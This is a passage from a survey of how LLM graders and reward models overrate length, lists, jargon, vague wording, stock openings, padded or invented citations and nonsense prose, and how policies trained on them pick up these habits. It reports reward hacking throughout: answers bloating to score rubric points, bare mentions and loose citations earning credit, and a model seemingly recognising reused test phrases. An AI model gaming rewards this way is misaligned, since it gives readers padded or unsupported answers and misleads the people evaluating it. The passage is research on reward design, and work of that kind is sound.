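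A model with a strong default length should also have trouble when a user asks for a very different one. *LIFEBench* (2025) tested models on requests for exact, minimum and maximum word counts. Every model could reliably meet minimums of up to 512 words, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently met a minimum of 8,192. Most models handled moderate lengths but struggled at both extremes. A default length would produce this pattern, but so would poor counting or weak long-form writing. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

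One result from the benchmark suggests that training a model to write long texts can also lengthen its answers to requests that call for short ones. Two LongWriter models, which their developers had adapted for long texts, tended to write more than other models under most of the length limits, and they followed the short limits less well.

### Useful content and padding

Longer answers are often better, as OpenAI acknowledges in explaining its length adjustment. But length alone is not evidence that the extra material helps, and a shorter answer can be better. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.1 before any adjustment, compared with 57.2 for GPT-5.5, though its answers were about 600 characters shorter.

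*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to separating useful content from padding in rubric training. The team trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts, with a weighted sum of the criteria as the reward, and the model's answers became four times as long. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's ordinary criteria but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the consensus criteria, which physicians wrote and the team kept out of training. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the answer not bury the referral in verbose text.

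The team first tried shortening the answers by halving the token limit during training. This cut their length by 42%, but the score on the physicians' criteria hardly changed, at 27.1. The team concludes that length did not cause the damage. That goes a little too far, because the answers had quadrupled in length and were still about 2.3 times their original length after the cut. The result does show that a policy trained with a lower token limit won't necessarily drop the least useful material.

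Changing how the reward added up the criteria worked better. The team grouped related criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, so a passing mention of one item earned nothing by itself. Grouping alone, with no rewording, raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 34.9. The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8. When both policies had the same limit of 2,048 tokens, LLM judges given no rubric preferred ProRubric's answers to the ordinary policy's, which were of similar length, in 83% of decided comparisons in medicine and 79% in science.

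ProRubric's answers still averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model, which still did better on the physicians' criteria. ProRubric's reward still adds up the groups, so covering another group can increase it. Physicians wrote the criteria, but an LLM judge applied them, and no patients or clinicians compared the answers.

The team also ran a preference test on the reward itself by making small edits to the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases:

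| Edit | Change in the ordinary rubric reward |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | about +1 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

Losing the most important advice barely changed the reward when compared with the effect of a paraphrase, which gives a rough idea of the noise. A bare mention did raise the reward, although it is padding by almost any standard.

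Another set of edits added correct, relevant information that no criterion required. These edits raised the medical reward by 22.7 points, about three times the gain from naming an item. The judge may have loosely credited the information under criteria on related subjects. But in all four domains tested, the additions lowered a separate redundancy rating by 25 to 38 points, more than naming an item did. This means that even correct, relevant information can be padding if the reader doesn't need it.

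How much the reader needs also depends on the task. On ResearchQA, where a good answer is supposed to be broad, the ordinary rubric policy scored 62.9 and ProRubric 61.1. Training on the ordinary rubric sum raised the team's appropriateness score by 16 points in writing but lowered it in medicine, science and dialogue. The team can't yet explain the difference, but suggests that policies trained on writing may work new material into the text instead of adding it at the end.

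## Headings, lists, jargon and vague wording

Two answers of the same length can earn different scores if one breaks its points into a list or uses more technical terms. Researchers have tested many graders for such preferences, but far fewer have trained a policy on a biased grader to see how the policy's writing changes.

### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested graders on five features: extra length, list-like structure, jargon, agreement with the user (sycophancy) and vagueness. By vagueness they mean many general claims in place of a few specific ones. Existing answers that contain jargon differ from those without it in many other ways, so the team made its own pairs with a method called RATE:

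1. GPT-4o answers a question.
2. It rewrites the answer to exaggerate one feature, for example by adding jargon.
3. It rewrites the result to take the feature out again.
4. The grader compares the two rewrites and never sees the original answer.

The third step matters because rewriting can change an answer in unplanned ways, such as by smoothing its grammar. A grader comparing a rewrite with the original might favor the rewrite only because it reads more smoothly. When both answers are rewrites, most of these side effects should cancel out.

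The team used 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from users of Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy questions each expressed an opinion, and the vagueness questions were about research on language processing, which require specific answers. Three people compared each pair of answers, and the majority decided. The graders were three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and four reward models trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data.

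### Where graders and people disagreed

The reward models gave the higher score to the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, the vaguer one in about 61%, the longer one in 60.1% and the one with more jargon in 47.5%. People chose the more structured answer about as often, but they chose the longer answer in only 33.7% of pairs and the one with more jargon in 20.9%. The reward models were therefore close to neutral on jargon, which people clearly disliked.

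Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on an average of 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement was lowest for structure, at 12.6%, and above 50% for jargon and vagueness. Two graders who picked the version with jargon at random, one 47.5% of the time and the other 20.9%, would disagree on about 49% of pairs, so the reward models' choices on jargon were almost unrelated to what people preferred.

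The LLM judges differed from people most on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did.

The human votes are an unreliable standard for some features. Bharadwaj and colleagues report agreement on a scale from 67%, where the three voters always split two to one, to 100%, where they always agreed. Agreement on length was 71.9%, so the voters were unanimous in only about one case in six. Agreement on vagueness was higher, at 85.7%, but those voters were on the research team and knew what the experiment was about.

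The edits may also have changed more than one feature. In the published example of vagueness, the vague answer is a series of eight labelled topics, while the specific answer is written in ordinary paragraphs. A grader biased toward lists might choose the vague answer because of its layout.

### How a preference gets into a reward model

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork data to look for the source of these preferences. When only one of the two answers was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. On the edited pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. They suggest that reward models pick up small imbalances in their training data and exaggerate them.

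That is plausible, but the analysis is correlational, and the structured answers may have been preferred because they were also better. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test in *From Lists to Emojis* by varying the training data. They removed every comparison that contained bold text or lists from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had the formatting and the other was the same answer without it. They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 pairs for each format. An unbiased model would choose the formatted version about half the time.

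| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Chose bold version | Chose list version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Even the smallest addition, at most about a hundred pairs, created a clear preference for lists. The added pairs were unusually easy to learn from because they differed only in format and the list was always the preferred response. The experiment therefore shows that a small amount of biased data can create this preference, but it doesn't measure how much biased data a typical dataset contains.

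Deleting all the formatted answers removed 57% of the comparisons and made the reward model less accurate. Keeping the data and training the model to score quality and formatting separately worked better, cutting the preference for lists from 92.5% to 54% with little or no loss of accuracy.

### Retraining the reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues instead tried to fix the reward model by training it on pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature always lost. To make these pairs, they took comparisons in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer. Each feature needed only 500 to 1,000 such pairs, though structure and jargon also needed some ordinary comparisons.

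Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often reward models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The results varied a lot by feature. The table gives them in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose it | Change in disagreement with people |
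|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Agreement improved by more than chance could easily explain only for vagueness and jargon. The slight drop for structure and sycophancy may be noise, but this method would also be expected to cause it, because the reward models had not been choosing either feature more often than people did, and the new pairs trained them to choose it less.

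The repair also covers only the faults the team already knew about. An earlier project had retrained a reward model to remove several other biases. When Zhang and colleagues tested the retrained model, its preference for lists was 84%, up from 68.5% in the original model.

### What human voters like

Chatbot Arena provides much larger samples of human preference. Its ranking uses a Bradley–Terry regression, which estimates a strength for each model from the results of its comparisons. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the organization then behind the site, added "style control", which includes differences in style in the same regression:

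chance that A beats B = logistic(strength of A − strength of B + style terms)

Each style term is a coefficient multiplied by the difference between the two answers in one feature. The features are length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The models' estimated strengths then show how they would rank if their answers had the same style, much as length control does for AlpacaEval. Arena reported that this adjustment changed the ranking.

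A later version, described in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emojis and emotional tone. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. The coefficients were 0.238 for length, 0.029 for headings and for very positive answers, 0.020 for lists, 0.014 for bold text and −0.004 for emojis. If two models are equally strong, a one-unit advantage in length on the regression's scale raises a model's chance of winning to 56%, while a one-unit advantage in headings raises it to 51%.

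Voters therefore favor formatting, as the graders do, but only weakly once length is taken into account. These are correlations, and answers with headings may win votes because models that use headings on a given kind of question also answer it better. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another leaderboard based on human votes that corrects for length, formatting and loading time.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) compares how people and LLM judges choose between two versions of an answer with the same content, one formatted and one in plain prose. Two people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average. Four of the five LLM judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs, while GPT-4o chose it in 53%. Because there were only 30 pairs, the human figure could reflect a mild preference or none.

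It is still far below the roughly 90% preference for structure among Bharadwaj's voters. The difference may come from the edits. GPT-4o had instructions to make an answer "more structured", which can mean ordering its points better as well as adding bullets, and people may care much more about the order than the bullets.

### Judges in 2026

Newer judges have lost some biases, but the largest recent comparison did not test for most of those discussed here. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, gave almost perfectly consistent verdicts when the test was repeated but were strongly influenced by which answer came first, so consistency is poor evidence that a judge is unbiased.

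For every judge, the correlation between length and verdict was below 0.011. Norman and colleagues conclude that the bias towards length has become small, at least with the single set of instructions they used. But the figures are suspiciously close to zero. Across the benchmark's 2,391 comparisons, even two unrelated quantities would typically have a correlation of 0.01 to 0.02, so the measure may be missing an effect. The team did not test formatting, jargon or vagueness.

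*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers twelve biases and finds that many of them severely affect most judges, including strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tests newer judges, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with a prompt that tells them to ignore the answers' order and length. It therefore measures the bias that remains after a warning, and a judge used in training may not get that warning.

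### From the grader to the trained model

Zhang and colleagues then trained policies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already used a lot of bold text and lists. They trained each policy with DPO on the model's own answers, ranked by one of their reward models. The reward model with extra bold examples produced a policy that used more bold text, and the one with extra examples of both formats increased both. Because the reward models differed only in a small part of their training data, this is good evidence that a grader's bias can pass to a policy.

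Bold text and lists also became more common with the reward model that had no added examples, even though it had chosen the list version only 51% of the time. A direct preference for lists can hardly explain the increase. Lists may have been more common in answers that scored well for other reasons.

The team also compared training methods, starting from a model that used less formatting. Methods that kept scoring new answers from the model being trained, including PPO, increased formatting more than a single round of DPO did. Iterative DPO produced about as much formatting after one round on 20,000 prompts as single-round DPO did with 60,000. GRPO also scores new answers throughout training, so rubric training may also amplify a judge's preferences.

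A rubric can lead a judge to reward formatting even if the judge has no preference for it. The RubricHub rubric for nursemaid's elbow, for example, required a titled section and a numbered list.

The evidence about jargon and vagueness covers only the grader, because Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy with their reward models, either before or after the repair.

### Stock openings and closings

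Trained models also tend to begin and end their answers in the same few ways. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) noticed this while studying honesty in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. Their models answered questions when they had a reason to hide something, such as a data breach. A lie detector flagged suspicious answers for more careful labelling, and the labels trained a reward model, which then trained the policy.

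Nearly all answers from the smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, opened with "Unfortunately", usually followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose". The Llama models had milder habits, such as opening with "Certainly" and closing with an offer of more information. GPT-4o, as judge, rated the largest Llama models' answers the least formulaic.

The team suspects that the Qwen model had found a style that earned a high reward regardless of content. An apologetic opening suits an answer that admits to bad news, and many of the answers that used it were truthful. But the team did not compare how often the openings appeared before and after reinforcement learning. Published samples from larger Llama models contain both "Unfortunately" and "Certainly" after supervised fine-tuning alone, so the phrases may have come from the example answers used in fine-tuning, and the reward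 may then have made them more common.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to act as a counsellor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. Many replies also ended with a question that offered the patient two options.

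In a second run, a language model read a sample of answers every five training steps and wrote rules against faults that the reward model seemed to favour. A judge checked every answer, which lost 0.5 points for each rule it broke. Opening with "Okay" became more common, as before, until a rule covering such openings took effect, then declined. When the model was trained without penalties, more than 90% of its replies broke at least one of the 20 rules by the end of training. The rules also covered stacked questions and overuse of dashes.

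The rise of "Okay" from almost nothing is much stronger evidence linking the habit to this training than there is for "Unfortunately". But as with OpenAI's goblins, it is unclear whether the reward favoured the word itself, because the team did not rescore the replies with "Okay" removed.

The habits came with a loss of quality, at least according to LLM judges. On MindEval, a counselling benchmark scored from 1 to 6, the policy trained without penalties peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, while the policy trained with penalties ended at 3.80. The largest drop was in the rating for natural, unrepetitive language.

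Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the reward model, as Bharadwaj's team had. They added about 15,000 comparisons in which a good reply without the faults beat one with them. A policy trained on the new reward model still improved at first and then got worse, but it developed mostly different faults. A repaired reward model may therefore need further checks during training, even if it no longer favours the original faults.

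### When formatting helps a reader

Bharadwaj's voters preferred structure, which is a good reason not to treat every list as a defect. A list works well for sequential steps or warning signs to check, because the reader can find one item without rereading the rest. Arguments are less suited to lists because each point depends on the one before, and splitting them up can remove the words that connect them.

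Whether jargon helps depends on the reader. GPT-4o was told to add terms suited to a technically proficient audience, but the voters were members of the public, and specialists might have chosen differently. Jargon can sway expert graders too. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how to grade legal answers, cites research showing that law exam grades rise with length and legal jargon, although such exams may also test whether students use the right terms.

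Stock phrases, such as "Okay" at the start of a reply or "Unfortunately" before bad news, are harmless in a single answer but tiresome when the same person reads them every day. A grader that scores one answer at a time cannot detect this repetition. Adding earlier turns to the grader's input may not solve this. Baldo and colleagues trained on conversations of up to four replies and gave the reward model the policy's previous replies, but the quality of the counselling still declined late in training.

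## Padded citations in answers that draw on sources

Research assistants built on language models search the web and write answers with links to their sources. Links let readers check claims, but they also make an answer look well researched to someone who never opens them. A grader that doesn't open the links can therefore reward a model for adding useless ones.

A citation is padding if it adds no support to the answer. It may:

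- lead to a page that does not back the sentence it follows
- repeat a source that the answer has already cited for the same point
- add another source to a point that needs no more support
- name a work that does not exist.

Some bad references have causes other than padding. Naboulsi's *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes the usual explanation for invented references, which is that the model hasn't learned the right one and produces a plausible substitute. That could happen even if no grader had ever rewarded citations.

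Citations to real sources that don't support the claim can be much more common than citations to invented ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that only 53.2% of 5,140 legal citations produced by 15 models were correct. Another 45.2% pointed to a real provision that did not support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to one that did not exist. A grader that checked only whether each provision existed would have caught about one in thirty of the faulty citations. Many of these were probably honest mistakes rather than padding, though a wrong article number looks the same in either case.

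### What readers and judges prefer

In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Chen and colleagues added fake references to answers to see whether judges would favour those answers. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) uses the same method to test LLM judges for "authority bias", adding references to books and websites and quotations from famous people. Because the rest of the answer stays the same, the method isolates the effect of the reference. However, the judges date from 2024 or earlier, and a planted reference may be easier to spot than one that a model has worked into its own text.

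*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes on answers from real search systems between March and May 2025. Visitors to a website put a question to two anonymous models and voted for the better answer. The team added differences in style to a Bradley–Terry regression, as Chatbot Arena does for its style control, and found a coefficient of 0.209 for the number of citations. Between two equally strong models, a one-unit advantage in citations on the regression's scale would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 55%.

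The team then used a language model to check the citations in about 800 conversations. The model split the answers into claims, read each cited page and classified it as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. Voters favoured supporting and irrelevant citations almost equally, with coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Voters also favoured longer answers (coefficient 0.334), which have room for more citations. Models that retrieve more pages cite more of them and may also write better answers. However, reasoning models cited fewer sources than similar models without reasoning, yet the three best reasoning models won more than 60% of their comparisons on average. The "irrelevant" label also includes some citations that support most of a claim, such as when the claim goes slightly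 beyond its source, and a voter could reasonably find those citations useful.

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) later found nearly the opposite for researchers. They analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers chose between two answers to a scientific question, both drawing on the same retrieved documents. Their regression separated the number of citations from citation diversity, which is highest when an answer spreads its citations evenly over many sources. It also controlled for each answer's length and how much content it had that the other lacked. Four open models then judged the same pairs. The table shows how the chance of winning changes, in percentage points, when an answer's advantage in one feature grows by one standard deviation.

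| Who chose | More diverse sources | More citations |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | not significant |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | not significant |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 |

When source diversity stays the same, extra citations are mostly repeats, so the researchers may have disliked seeing the same source repeatedly. They may also have been more critical of citations than Search Arena's visitors. The researchers could open the sources, while the four LLM judges saw only the text of the answers, yet all four gave more weight to diversity than the researchers did. A policy trained on such a judge could learn to cite many different sources whether or not they support its claims. However, these judges are well behind today's best models, and they differed in how they treated the number of citations.

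### What the rewards ask for

Rubrics for research assistants often ask for references. For *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), human experts wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 research tasks. One of the six categories of criteria, "Use of References", covers whether an answer includes citations where a reader would expect them and whether they are specific and relevant and support its claims. In the example given, a good summary of recent findings on language models cites key papers and links its claims to sources.

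The judge receives only the task, the answer and the criterion, so it can check that a reference is present and sounds right, but not what the source contains. An answer can therefore meet a criterion that asks for support just by including a plausible reference. ResearchRubrics does include negative criteria for faults such as irrelevance and verbosity, so excess references could lower the score if an expert wrote a criterion against them.

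Sharma and colleagues also compare two commercial products. Gemini Deep Research gave 111 citations with 81% accuracy, and Perplexity gave 31 with 90% accuracy. Gemini therefore had about 21 inaccurate citations and Perplexity about three, yet Gemini met 67.7% of the rubric and Perplexity met 56.6%. The products differ in many other ways, including the length of their reports, so the citations may have had little to do with Gemini's higher score.

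ResearchRubrics is a test, but similar criteria also appear in training. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter research assistant with rubrics that change as the model does:

1. Before training, GPT-4.1 reads search results for each question and writes an initial rubric, which stays in use throughout.
2. During training, the policy searches for information and writes several answers to the question.
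3. GPT-4.1 compares the answers and writes new criteria for strengths and faults that the existing rubric misses.
4. GPT-4.1-mini scores the answers. Among the new criteria, the system drops any that give every answer the same score and keeps those that separate the answers most.

The last step limits how long a simple requirement for references can matter. Once every answer has a citation, a new criterion requiring one no longer distinguishes between them, so the system drops it.

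DR Tulu also has a separate citation reward, which uses the retrieved text. A judge splits the answer into claims and gives each one two scores. Recall is 1 if the cited text fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it supports part of it and 0 if it doesn't support it. Precision is 1 if the cited text is relevant and 0 if it isn't. A claim without a citation gets a precision of 1, and its recall is 1 if it needs no source and 0 if it does. The two are then combined:

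claim score = 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision)

citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of cited sources that the search really returned

A third reward, for format, is much easier to satisfy. It gives 0.3 of its 1 point for including at least one citation, whatever the source contains. It soon reached its maximum and stopped affecting training. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar mixture, with half the total reward from the rubric and a fifth from citation quality.

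### Precision and recall for ten claims

Precision usually means the share of citations that support their claims, and recall usually means the share of claims needing a source that have adequate support. The definitions in DR Tulu's reward are slightly different.

Suppose an answer makes ten claims that all need a source, but the search found support for only six. A sparse version cites one good source for each of those six and leaves the other four uncited. A padded version puts two links after every claim. Six of its 20 links support the claims they follow, and the other 14 lead to real pages from the search that don't support those claims.

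| | Sparse answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with a link | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Supporting citations | 6 of 6 | 6 of 20 |
| Precision | 100% | 30% |
| Recall | 60% | 60% |
| DR Tulu's citation reward | 0.76 | 0.76 |

A criterion that requires a link after every claim favours the padded answer. Ordinary precision penalises the padding, but DR Tulu's reward does not. Its judge reads all the sources for a claim together, so adding a useless link to a good one probably doesn't lower the score. The four unsupported claims score 0 in both versions, and every link leads to a page that the search returned. Both answers therefore get a reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76.

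If the judge decides that the links partly support two of the four remaining claims, those two score 0.67 each and the padded answer's reward rises to 0.84. Deleting all four unsupported claims would raise the citation reward to 1. But the answer may earn points on the main rubric for making those claims, so the policy could still gain overall by keeping them and adding loosely related links.

Other projects have added rules against particular kinds of padding. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a search agent whose reward depends on whether its cited documents contain every step needed to reach the answer. An agent could meet that requirement by citing everything it retrieved, which the paper calls "citation hacking", so a judge also deducts points for irrelevant citations. *Thomson* (2026) checks citations against databases and rewards an answer for using distinct sources, to stop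 the model from repeating one that is sure to pass. However, this rule could encourage a model to cite many sources that add nothing.

Giving a judge more information doesn't guarantee a careful check. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges could tell if a cited document was still in force. With a correct record of which documents had replaced which, the judges did almost as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers deleted some entries from the record, the judges missed many replaced documents that they could have caught from the texts alone, usually without expressing doubt. After a warning that the record was incomplete, three of the four judges went most of the way back to the results they had produced with no record, including the false alarms.

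### What happened during training

DR Tulu's citations became much more accurate during reinforcement learning, which checked whether they supported the model's claims. On a benchmark of questions about scientific literature, precision (the share of citations that support their claims) rose from 65.3% after supervised fine-tuning to 90.5% in the final model, and recall rose from 51.6% to 71.6%.

It is less clear which reward was responsible, because the run combined evolving rubrics with rewards for citations, searching and format. The main run used the citation reward for only the first 650 steps. Shao and colleagues then compared training from step 650 to step 1,300 with and without it. The overall scores on the literature benchmark were 86.4 with the reward and 86.7 without. Citation precision and recall make up half of that score, so a collapse in either would probably have lowered it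 noticeably. The policy may already have learned to cite carefully by step 650, or the rubrics may have been enough to maintain the habit. Leaving the reward out from the start would have been a stronger test.

These results also do not show whether the number of citations rose, because they include no figure for the fine-tuned model to compare with the final model's average of 35.8 per answer on the literature benchmark. The number alone would be a poor measure of padding anyway. Ai2 ScholarQA, which follows a fixed procedure for reviewing papers, averaged 61.2 citations per answer with a precision of 92.4%. OpenAI Deep Research averaged 79.6 with a precision of 77.4%, in answers about three times as long.

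Checking for support can also create a new shortcut, because the policy is certain to pass the check if it copies a sentence word for word from the source. Shao and colleagues give such copying as an example of a fault that the evolving rubrics can detect and penalize.

Some of the older kind of padding may also survive. One published answer from DR Tulu, about a gene variant linked to migraine, has almost 40 citations to 14 sources. It supports a recommendation for laboratory experiments by citing a page titled "Total 90 pathogenic variants reported for Spinocerebellar ataxia type 6", which sounds like a list of variants and is unlikely to contain advice on experiments. This is only one answer, and repeating a source is reasonable when it supports several claims.

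Naboulsi counted citations across training, but in models that answered from memory without a search tool. Twelve checkpoints from three families of open models answered 900 questions about law, science and medicine, each question with four different prompts. The table shows the average number of citations per answer.

| Model | Base | Fine-tuning | DPO | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.26 | 0.89 | 1.37 | 1.41 |
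| Tülu 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.91 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.09 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 1.31 |

Most of the increase came with supervised fine-tuning, and DPO added nearly all the rest. The odds that an answer contained an invented citation also rose, to about 10 times those of the base models after fine-tuning and 17 times after DPO, with no further rise in the final models. This is partly because the base models rarely cited anything.

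The flat final stage provides little evidence about rubrics. For the two Tülu models, that stage was reinforcement learning with rewards that a program could verify, so a judge's preference for references had no obvious way to influence it. The earlier rise does show that a model can acquire the habit before rubric training begins.

Naboulsi also built a simple scorer that rated answers only on the number of citations and how plausible they seemed, without checking whether they existed. It scored the final OLMo model's answer above the base model's in 85.8% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, it scored them differently in only 48 of 904 pairs, so its scores depended almost entirely on quantity. No developer used this scorer as a reward, but it illustrates how a grader that counted sources without checking them would give higher scores to models that cite more.

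### Prompts, products and readers' tastes

A prompt can cause much of this without any further training. Naboulsi added a request for at least two academic citations to some questions. In post-trained models, the estimated share of answers with an invented citation rose from 34.2% with no extra instruction to 73.7% with the request. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources gave 45.5%, so length explains only a small part of the rise. The exact figures are uncertain because the automated checks made mistakes. Naboulsi checked a sample by hand and found that 78% of the citations marked as invented really were. Without a later correction to the checks, the estimated rise is smaller, from 31.7% to 57.2%.

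A prompt that demands a fixed number of references makes it hard for the model to say that it found too few. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) suggests that models given such prompts can meet the requirement with references of little substance instead of admitting uncertainty. Post-training could still be involved, since it teaches models to follow such requests. Naboulsi acknowledges that ordinary instruction-following could explain the results and concludes that reward hacking is possible but not proven.

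Product design also affects how many sources a model cites. In Search Arena, systems set to retrieve more material from the web cited more sources. Developers also tell AI research assistants to cite heavily. In the prompt for their GPT-5 comparison, Shao and colleagues ask for a citation for every nontrivial claim, and a model following it may add a weak link to a sentence that would be better without one. Fine-tuning can then pass heavy citation on to other models. DR Tulu learned its early behaviour from examples written largely by GPT-5, so it had examples of how densely to cite before any rubric scored its answers.

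Readers' preferences could have the same effect as a biased judge. A reward model trained on votes like those in Search Arena may reward irrelevant citations nearly as much as supporting ones. One trained on votes from the researchers in Hou and colleagues' data might instead penalize repeated citations.

Rubrics plausibly encourage padded citations, but no experiment has isolated them as the cause. An experiment could do this by training three copies of the same fine-tuned model with identical search tools and prompts. One copy's rubric would reward visible references, another's would reward only references whose text supports the claim, and the third's would not mention references. Counting supporting and useless citations throughout training would show whether the first copy added padding and whether checking the sources prevented it.

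## Literary and academic prose that model judges overrate

A grader that never opens links can mistake padded citations for research. Literary prose is even harder to check, because strange imagery may be inventive or meaningless. Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, found that OpenAI's models often rate meaningless imagery highly.

### Nonsense that scores well

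*ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP story in The Star, describes Heilig's tests. He started with a plain scene of a man walking down a rainy street and seeing a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate their literary quality out of 10. The most extreme versions were close to gibberish, including one that had an "eschaton pooling in existential void" and ended with "Photons whispering prayers".

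The models consistently gave the nonsense higher ratings. Heilig repeated the tests many times, on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and got the same result when he switched on reasoning, which makes a model work through a question before it answers. Reasoning could help a judge detect that a sentence makes no sense, but these judges apparently didn't lower their ratings for it.

The plain scene is a weak comparison, since many people would also prefer something more vivid to three flat sentences. A coherent but vivid version would be a better comparison, and so would ratings from human readers. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who had no part in the work, told AFP that it wasn't clear people were very different from the models. The story also gives no scores, so the size of the effect is unclear. But Heilig found that nonsense could also change the models' verdicts on arguments, sometimes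 for the worse, so the effect goes beyond a preference for ornate prose.

After publishing a similar experiment in August 2025, Heilig noticed that GPT had begun to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He suspected that OpenAI had taught the model to recognise them. The phrases could also have entered later training data without OpenAI intending it. In either case, a researcher who reuses published examples may wrongly conclude that a bias has gone when the model has only learned to recognise the test.

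A further hypothesis is that GPT-5 writes in a similar style because OpenAI trained it to please judges like these. OpenAI hasn't published the graders or rewards it used for GPT-5's literary writing, and a model may rate its own prose highly just because its judgments and its style come from the same training text. The goblin metaphors show that a reward for style can shape a model's prose this way, but they don't show that one caused GPT-5's literary style.

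### Model judges and expert writers

Published papers by skilled writers are a harder comparison than a plain scene. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a project at Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed one section, such as the introduction or the conclusion, from a well-written paper and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 served as both writers and judges. A judge saw the two versions in both orders and chose the better one.

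The judges preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. The team then asked GPT-5.6 for instructions that would produce a rubric for each missing section. With those rubrics, the model's version scored higher every time.

The rubrics mostly listed the claims, methods and results that a section had to convey. A replacement that restated material from the whole paper scored well, while the original lost points for details its writer had deliberately left out. Medical rubrics have the same bias towards coverage, but here the length was fixed, so the model gained by packing in more content. When the team set no length, models wrote sections up to two or three times as long as the originals, which tended to raise their scores further.

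Li and colleagues assume that the expert's section is the better one. That is reasonable for papers chosen for their quality, but a model may sometimes write a clearer abstract than a good researcher. No independent readers compared the originals with the replacements, so the percentages measure how often the judges disagreed with this assumption, which may differ from how often they were wrong.

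### Fitting the rubric to expert prose

The team's remedy was to adjust the instructions for writing rubrics until the rubrics favoured the experts:

1. A model follows the current instructions and writes a rubric for a missing section, without seeing the original.
2. A judge scores the expert's section and a model's replacement against that rubric.
3. Another model looks at the gap between the scores and the cases where the expert lost, then revises the instructions to widen the gap in the expert's favour.
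4. The cycle repeats several times, and the team keeps the best version of the instructions.

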